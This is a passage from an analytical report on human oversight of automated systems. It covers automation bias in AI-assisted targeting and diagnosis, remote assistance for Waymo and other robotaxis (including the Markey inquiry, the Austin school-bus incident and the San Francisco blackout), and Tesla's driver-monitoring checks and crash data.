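For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers worse. But the experimenters randomised the advice, not participants' knowledge, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too. The sample also represented the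 general public rather than trained military personnel, and no lives were at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Its 558 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. They could not look at the picture again, so deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it sounds. An officer who sees a name and a score but not the intelligence behind them is in much the same position.

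Expertise and more time don't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who received diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the group with sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All 44 doctors had training in using AI and far more than 20 seconds per case. The study was small, and doctors are not targeting officers, but the participants were qualified to spot the errors.

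The effort needed to reject a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. In a targeting cell, approving a target may take one click, while rejecting it may require an explanation to a commander who wants more targets. If the extra effort has the same effect there, the cell will approve more mistakes even when its members are careful.

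These experiments measure how far advice shifts a decision under artificial error rates, so their figures can't be applied directly to Lavender or Maven. A working system may be wrong much less often, which would make each error harder to notice. A military could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known ones in its own target lists.

### When a short review can still be real

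Twenty seconds is enough to approve a target if other people have already reviewed it and planned the strike. Defense One (2026) describes the usual stages before a US strike. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. By the time the commander approves a target, people might have spent many hours on it, and the commander needs to ask only whether anything has changed, which takes a few seconds.

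A later RUSI commentary argues for moving human judgement to this earlier stage, when people have full information and no time pressure. This is a sensible response to machine speed, and it is how planners control a Mars rover they can't steer. It works only if the early check uses evidence independent of the software and the final approver learns of anything that has happened since. Minab had an early check, and an analyst had found the mistake, but the correction never reached the people who approved the strike.

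According to the officers, Lavender lacked the early check on individual names. Staff had validated a sample of the list, which helped them judge the system but was a poor basis for judging any particular person on it. For the 37,000 people listed, the 20-second review may have been the only time a person examined their individual case.

Early checking also works better for buildings than for people. An analyst can establish in advance whether someone is a fighter, but not where they will be on the night of the attack or who will be with them. Officers told Abraham that the army sometimes bombed a house after the intended target had left, because nobody had verified in real time that he was still inside. A reviewer can learn the most about a strike on a person at home in the last few minutes before it, and a 20-second check that the target is a man doesn't use that time.

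## Robotaxis: from remote driving to remote advice

In most robotaxis, or driverless taxis, a remote worker advises the software when it is unsure what to do, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. This reverses the roles in a targeting cell, where software makes suggestions and a person approves them. Alphabet's Waymo and most of its American competitors insist that these workers only advise. But their advice can determine what a car does if the software has no better information of its own.

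### Driving, advising and watching

A remote worker can do three jobs. In remote driving, which is ordinary teleoperation, the worker drives the car. In remote assistance, the worker sends information or a suggestion while the onboard software drives. In monitoring, the worker watches for problems in cars that have not sent a request.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows remote assistance but not remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes how Aurora's software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, contrasts this kind of system with those of Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi services whose remote operators can drive the cars. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, so not every company began with it.

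Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025 and permits remote driving as a last resort. A remote worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This allows Tesla to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the speed limit keeps the effect of the delay small.

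Some remote advice comes close to driving. Motional's workers can propose two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. If a Waymo car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a worker can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle. In February 2026 Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

### One request from start to finish

Miller gives the example of a construction zone where cones close one of two lanes, but some have been knocked over. The software detects the cones but has low confidence about which lane is open. The car slows or stops, and sends a request with its camera and sensor data.

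Waymo sends the request to an available agent from a general pool who is certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the pictures and replies, for example, that the left lane is open. Other requests need only a yes or a no, and the hardest ones need a suggested path around an obstacle. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to read and respond.

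While it waits for an agent, the software keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If the agent answers first, the software checks the answer against what the sensors show. If the agent suggests the left lane and it looks clear, the car proceeds. If something is in the way, the software can wait, ask for clarification or reject the suggestion. In a 2024 Waymo video, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the exchange ends, Waymo logs it and the agent returns to the pool.

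A car that waits for an answer is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because it acts only with a person's approval. Waymo's cars wait for answers to some questions but resolve others themselves and drive on without needing a person, so no single description of the agents' role covers every request.

### Stopping when no answer arrives

Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all say that if an agent is busy or the link fails, the vehicle brings itself to a safe state, usually by pulling over. An Aurora truck might leave the freeway, and a Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. Motional may send someone to a car that its remote workers can't help.

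Unlike a drone, a car can stop, but a stopped car is an obstacle, and a safe place to stop may be hard to reach. The staff of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, point out that this fallback works only if the car can pull over without advice, but the car requested advice because its software was uncertain how to proceed.

### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote workers. All seven refused to disclose how often these workers intervene, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published on 31 March.

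The companies mostly called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility added that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance because the software resolves most of them itself. Both are fair objections to a simple count. But Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, which would avoid Waymo's objection, and Waymo withheld that too. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. This shows that the mix of problems changed, but not how often its cars needed help.

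The companies were more forthcoming about delays and about what their workers can do.

| Company | Most that a remote worker can do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from car to worker, 80 ms back |
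| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Suggest a path; prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats the range of average delays, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The difference in delay between Waymo's American and overseas centres is a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to read a request and reply. The wait for a free agent matters far more, and these figures don't include it.

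Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with overseas staff. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Regardless of latency, Markey's office worries about this licensing arrangement and about whether foreign law would govern the agents' data protection.

### Wrong advice about a school bus

The companies argue that advice isn't control, because their software does the driving. Waymo's software handles steering, braking and collision avoidance in real time, and it can reject a suggestion. Waymo's remote agents don't follow a journey from start to finish, as an aircraft dispatcher does. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance. A car that never asked for help would have to stop or guess when a situation was unclear.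 Miller adds that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers in such situations, and people don't conclude from this that they can't drive.

An incident in Austin shows where this argument falls short. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the federal investigators' preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

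The car had stopped correctly and moved off only after the agent gave the wrong answer, so the agent probably determined the outcome. The software might eventually have driven on anyway. Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

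The software's ability to reject bad advice was little help in Austin. It can refuse a path when its sensors detect a cyclist, but this mistake was about what the bus's signals meant. The car had sent the request because its software was uncertain about their meaning, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer. Patriot crews likewise had little basis for overruling their software's classifications.

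Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither problem is likely to have caused the error, because the agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres, which have the shorter delays. A rule requiring all remote workers to be in the United States would not have prevented it.

The agent in Michigan was formally only an adviser but probably had a decisive effect, which is the reverse of nominal control. Job descriptions can therefore understate or exaggerate human influence.

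### Estimating how often people help

Without the companies' figures, an outsider can only put limits on how often agents intervene. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is 43 cars per agent. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. An agent who never paused could answer 120 requests an hour. If every car were running, the limit would be

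70 agents × 120 requests per hour ÷ 3,000 cars = 2.8 requests per car per hour.

This is an upper limit under those assumptions, and the true figure could be far lower. If agents were busy every second, their queue would keep growing, so a well-run service needs spare capacity. Some of the 70 also have other duties, such as responding to collisions and arranging towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

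The ceiling also depends on the assumptions. If each request took ten seconds, the ceiling would be 8.4 requests per car per hour. If only half the cars were running at once, each could receive 5.6 thirty-second answers an hour. The ceiling applies only to requests that agents answer. Cars could send many more if the software resolved the rest before an agent spent any time on them.

Human Progress quotes a newsletter, The AV Market Strategist, which argues that 70 agents could cover 3,000 vehicles only if the cars handled the vast majority of driving situations themselves. This is right when measured by time, since agents with 43 cars each can spend at most 2.3 percent of their time on each car, or 4.7 percent if half the fleet is parked. The ratio is much weaker evidence that the cars travel far without help. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, and 70 agents each answering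 a request every 30 seconds could have helped once every 2.8 miles.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed figures in November 2023, after The New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex city driving. Cruise told CNBC that a car requested help every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, each worker would have been busy between 30 and 80 percent of the time. Vogt also said that the software resolved many sessions before a person looked at them.

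If half of Waymo's fleet was running at a time, Cruise's rates would fit under the ceilings for Waymo, so we can't conclude from Waymo's staffing that its cars needed less help than Cruise's did. Waymo says better software has materially reduced its requests per mile, which is plausible after years of development, but it hasn't published the rate.

California's disengagement reports don't measure how often self-driving cars receive remote advice. Companies testing these cars had to report when the self-driving mode was switched off because the technology failed or because safety required a test driver to take over. A car that stops, receives advice and drives on stays in self-driving mode, so the session isn't counted. The reports also covered only testing, not commercial service.

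In its letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) noted a large discrepancy in reported disengagement rates. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, about one every 29,000 miles. An anonymous former remote operator told Reuters in 2021 that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Different definitions could account for much of the gap, but the office calls the explanation unclear.

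According to the same newsletter, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, because they were concerned about traffic safety and job losses among taxi drivers. They have since loosened the requirement, and Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in early 2025 that it had reached one operator per 20 vehicles and was aiming for one per 30 by the end of that year. A required ratio makes it more likely that somebody is free to help, but it doesn't show whether the help improves the outcome. Ratios are also hard to compare between companies, because an operator who may have to drive a car needs more time per car than an agent who answers questions.

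### The San Francisco power cut

A staffing ratio that works in an ordinary hour can fail when many cars need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

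Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that oversees robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

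At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute for the entire fleet. If 500 cars in San Francisco had sent requests at the same moment, the last would have waited more than three and a half minutes, even with every agent serving only that city. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how quickly a queue can build up when one event causes hundreds of cars to request help. The machines-per-operator formula does not account for such an event.

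The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area during the outage. The company said that the total may include ordinary traffic delays and that, without an expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether a car needed help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other vehicles, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

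SFCTA says at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A city supervisor said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

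Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. That would have kept the queue shorter, but the software's design also contributed by making the cars wait in the road for a person. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may not be able to clear that kind of jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

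Outsiders learned the number of stops only because the state pressed Waymo for it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that the company had withheld the number from the commission. Waymo released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, the company still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during early deployment, then reduced it after the fleet grew and the step became a bottleneck. The change may be safe, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without serious trouble. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often agents had told a car not to proceed,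 but Waymo treats such figures as confidential.

### Fleets and rules in late 2026

Waymo's fleet grew by about half during 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, cites November recall filings covering 4,488 vehicles and puts the distance driven at six million miles a week. At February's ratio, a fleet of that size would need about 105 agents on duty. With 70 agents, each would cover 64 cars, and the maximum number of thirty-second requests they could handle would drop from 2.8 to 1.9 per car per hour.

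Rules for remote workers have developed more slowly. According to Markey's February letter, only Florida required them to be in the United States. No federal standard limited the delay on their connections, and no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty. The companies have their own policies, and Waymo says it tests 45 percent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. In March, Markey announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill on the workers' location, latency, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

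States have focused on robotaxis that cause obstructions. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new Texas regulations on licensing, emergency response plans and oversight, introduced after robotaxis blocked emergency crews.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further in November and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incursions in May. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that Waymo, which now operates in 15 cities,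 also limited its freeway service elsewhere.

Remote assistance can prevent an error like this only if the software detects its own uncertainty. If the three cars entered the closed zone without sending a request, no agent had a chance to stop them, because Waymo's agents don't watch cars between requests. Constant monitoring might catch such mistakes, but it would take far more than 70 people, and they would have trouble staying alert, the problem Bainbridge described.

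## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: the driver as supervisor

A Tesla owner can let the car steer, accelerate and brake, but must watch the road the whole time and step in when the software makes a mistake. Tesla therefore relies on its customers for constant supervision that Waymo would have to hire thousands of people to provide.

Tesla has offered two such systems. Autopilot holds a set speed, slows for vehicles ahead and keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, obeys traffic signals and turns at junctions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission asking European regulators to approve FSD, classifies the system as Level 2 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver is responsible for noticing and responding to hazards.

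Tesla stresses that the level describes this division of responsibility, not the software's capability. Someone who knows only that a car is Level 2 therefore can't tell how much its driver contributes. The car carries on unless the driver intervenes, so the driver can veto its actions but doesn't have to approve them.

### How the car checks that someone is watching

For years Autopilot measured a driver's attention only by torque, the small turning force of hands on the steering wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings in a 2020 Model 3. The car first showed a grey icon, a written message and a flashing blue light, without sound, for up to 15 seconds, long enough to travel more than 400 metres at 65 mph. Then the icon turned red and tones sounded. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed and Autopilot stayed unavailable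 for the rest of the trip.

A torque sensor can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is reading a phone. Tesla later added a cabin camera above the mirror that can detect phone use, according to Teslarati, a news site about the company. FSD now uses both the camera and the torque sensor. If a driver keeps ignoring its warnings, it displays an order to take over immediately and then brings the car to a stop.

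Tesla has repeatedly changed how strict these checks are. In July 2023 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the company about a configuration that let people use Autopilot for long periods without any prompt to touch the wheel (NHTSA (2023)). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that year that the company would gradually reduce these prompts as safety improved. A recall in December 2023 strengthened the warnings. Later updates relaxed the monitoring again but blocked some tricks that drivers had used to defeat it.

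One 2025 update made the camera less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, the release notes left this out, but Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed it and called it "much needed". Late that year, Musk said FSD would allow phone use depending on the surrounding traffic. Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and that Tesla's manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

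In mid-2026 the checks became stricter in some respects. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) lists better tracking of the driver's gaze and better handling of glasses. But strictness now also depends on the driving profile the owner selects. In owners' informal tests, the fast "Mad Max" profile gave warnings quickly, while "Standard" allowed long periods of phone use, according to Tesletter's *Issue 412*. The number of warnings a driver receives is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the software version and the profile.

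Tesla also began showing drivers how far they had travelled without intervening and their longest streak (Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*). A driver who wants to keep a streak going has a small reason to hesitate to intervene when the car does something doubtful, though it is unknown whether drivers actually do.

### Where drivers look

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used in-car cameras to record ordinary journeys. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, by Morando and colleagues, examines 290 occasions when drivers on highways chose to switch Autopilot off, and compares their gaze before and after. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer, most often down or at the central screen. Of these glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 percent in manual driving, according to ScienceAlert.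 At 65 mph, a car travels 58 metres in two seconds. Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less, and did not compensate with longer looks at the road ahead.

These drivers were not in danger and had already decided to take over, so they may have been paying more attention than usual. The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* supports this. It found that 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic looked away and took their hands off the wheel more as soon as they switched Autopilot on, and continued to do so until they were about to switch it off.

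Other studies found a gradual decline in attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied drivers of Volvos with a similar system. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The two results are compatible if drivers learn over several weeks how much attention they can withdraw, and then withdraw it as soon as the system is on. The MIT study's participants already owned their cars and had probably finished learning.

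Part of the difference between automated and manual driving may come from the road, because people tend to switch these systems on when driving is easy and might look away more on an easy road anyway. This selection effect can't readily explain a change over a month in the same people using the same system.

### Learning to satisfy the reminders

To study how drivers learn to use partial automation, Mueller and her colleagues from IIHS and MIT lent Model 3s to 14 people who had never used it, trained them, and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, about one every three miles.

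| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times that Autopilot locked a driver out | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Escalated warnings fell by almost two thirds, but around the reminders, drivers were spending more time with both hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before the car made a noise. If Tesla or a regulator had tracked only escalated warnings, supervision would have appeared to improve. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Most stopped the reminders by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another body part.

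About half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Because the message appeared on the central screen, drivers looked at the road only 56 percent of the time during a first-stage reminder, down from 77 percent just before it.

The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Researchers coded behaviour only around the reminders and could not determine where the driver was looking for about a third of the reminders. The cars did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor attention, so drivers of newer Teslas may find it harder to look away. But drivers were similarly distracted in a study of 29 volunteers using Volvo's system. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the system on than off, and one group was distracted for more than 30 percent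 of the time it was on (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024)).

### Hands, eyes and missed hazards

Hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver is supervising, even though they satisfy the car's own test. NHTSA examined crashes into stationary emergency vehicles and found that the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the data showed hands on the wheel in all 11. Nine of those cars gave no attention warning before the final minute, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

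Gaze is better evidence, because a driver who is looking at a phone can't see a parked fire engine. But looking at the road isn't enough. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of the drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

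Takeover time is the interval between a warning and the driver's response. In the Model 3 study, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back, during which a car at 65 mph travels 76 metres. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, examines a more demanding moment, when the automation switches itself off. In both studies the car begins the handover, but the most dangerous situation is one in which the car has missed a hazard and gives no signal.

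The best measure of supervision is therefore how often, and how early, a driver responds to a hazard that the software is not handling. Drivers catch some of these hazards. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of FSD, who described taking over when the car steered erratically or ran a red light. But drivers can describe only the mistakes they noticed. To measure what they miss, researchers need to know about every hazard, which is possible on a test track but much harder on public roads.

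### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

The main official finding on Tesla's driver monitoring comes from NHTSA (2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023 and set aside 489, for instance because the other vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in the other 145, it left a slippery road.

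NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use very freely, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update to strengthen the warnings. It acknowledged in its recall filing that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

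This finding makes the manufacturer partly responsible for whether the driver supervises. It doesn't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving, because NHTSA counted crashes without comparing them with the miles driven.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had crashed too, and part of the remedy was a setting that owners had to choose and could easily reverse. In October 2025 the agency began investigating FSD in 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it escalated a separate inquiry, covering 3.2 million cars, into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

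Public evidence of inattention has kept growing. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)). The videos show that the checks can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

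*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further fatal crashes found in federal filings, with redactions that limit what outsiders can learn. The word "engaged" can also mislead because the driver may have overridden the system, as investigators confirmed in another fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A count of crashes with the system on therefore needs an accompanying record of the driver's last inputs.

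### A professional supervisor in Tempe

Employing someone to watch doesn't solve the problem. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and Uber was paying an operator to supervise it.

The NTSB found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the collision. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

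The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction and Uber's poor oversight. The distraction was an example of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in control rooms. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers could have detected the problem before anyone died by watching video of operators, but they rarely reviewed it.

### What Tesla's crash figures can show

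An inattentive supervisor might be safer than an ordinary driver. People text and doze in manual cars too, and a car that holds its lane and brakes for traffic may prevent the crash that a three-second glance away from the road would otherwise cause. Neither the MIT nor the IIHS studies measured crash rates, so they can't rule this out.

Tesla's *Article 39* submission compares nearly two billion miles driven using FSD in 2025 to miles driven manually in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. FSD's rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 percent lower, depending on the type of road. Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences over so many miles.

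Other differences might affect the comparison between FSD and manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in snow or before a difficult junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

The size of FSD's advantage also depends heavily on the baseline. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports a much stronger claim by the company, that of a tenfold advantage over human drivers. In the European submission, FSD has a tenth of the major collisions on arterial roads only when compared with Teslas driven without active safety features. Compared with Teslas that have them, the advantage is about threefold. A manual driver can also have automatic braking, so the threefold figure is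 the fairer estimate of what FSD adds.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and driver together. Suppose supervised cars have one major collision every five million miles. That could mean the software alone would have one every 250,000 miles and drivers prevent 95 percent of them, or that the software alone would have one every five million miles and drivers prevent none. In the first case, removing the driver would mean 20 times as many collisions. Telling the two cases apart would require Tesla to publish how often drivers intervened and what the car would have done if they hadn't.

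Tesla also argues that its drivers stay alert. Of 513 million lane changes, only 2.5 percent came within seven seconds after a warning from its monitoring system. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and the measure depends on the system being evaluated. If Tesla makes the camera monitoring less strict, warnings become rarer even when drivers behave as before. Tesla is asking European regulators to let FSD start a manoeuvre even when the monitoring system has detected that the driver is inattentive.

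### Cars with nobody supervising inside

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin carried safety drivers at first, but by August 2026 the fleet appeared to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the city's streets. A tracking site counted more than 200 Teslas operating without a safety driver in six cities, according to *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026). Tesla's remote operators can move a stuck car slowly, but they cannot replace a driver who can brake at speed.

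The public evidence for FSD without a supervisor is much more limited than the evidence for FSD with one. Drivers prevented crashes during Tesla's billions of supervised miles, so those miles can't show how the software performs alone. Tesla's European submission lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. The direct evidence comes from the robotaxis, which Tesla said in October 2026 had driven nearly two million unsupervised miles (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

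Two million miles is too short a distance to judge the risk of death. At the US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would produce 0.024 deaths. Even zero deaths over that distance would be statistically compatible with a rate 100 times the national average. Minor collisions are common enough to be more informative, but the robotaxis mostly keep to low-speed routes in small zones, so the fair comparison is with people driving on the same streets.

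Lambert reports that Tesla still has a safety driver in every car it operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, and attributes this to the company's reluctance to give California the data it requires for more automated cars. Tesla now expects customers' own cars to run unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, at first only in its managed robotaxi fleet and within that fleet's zones. This is more cautious than letting owners sleep on any road, because Tesla can choose the routes and suspend the service.

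On 9 October NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites three links to video footage, with no reported crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. A Cybercab passenger could not brake in this situation as the driver of a supervised Tesla could, because the Cybercab has no pedals.

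## Mine trucks and port cranes: from remote operation to handling exceptions

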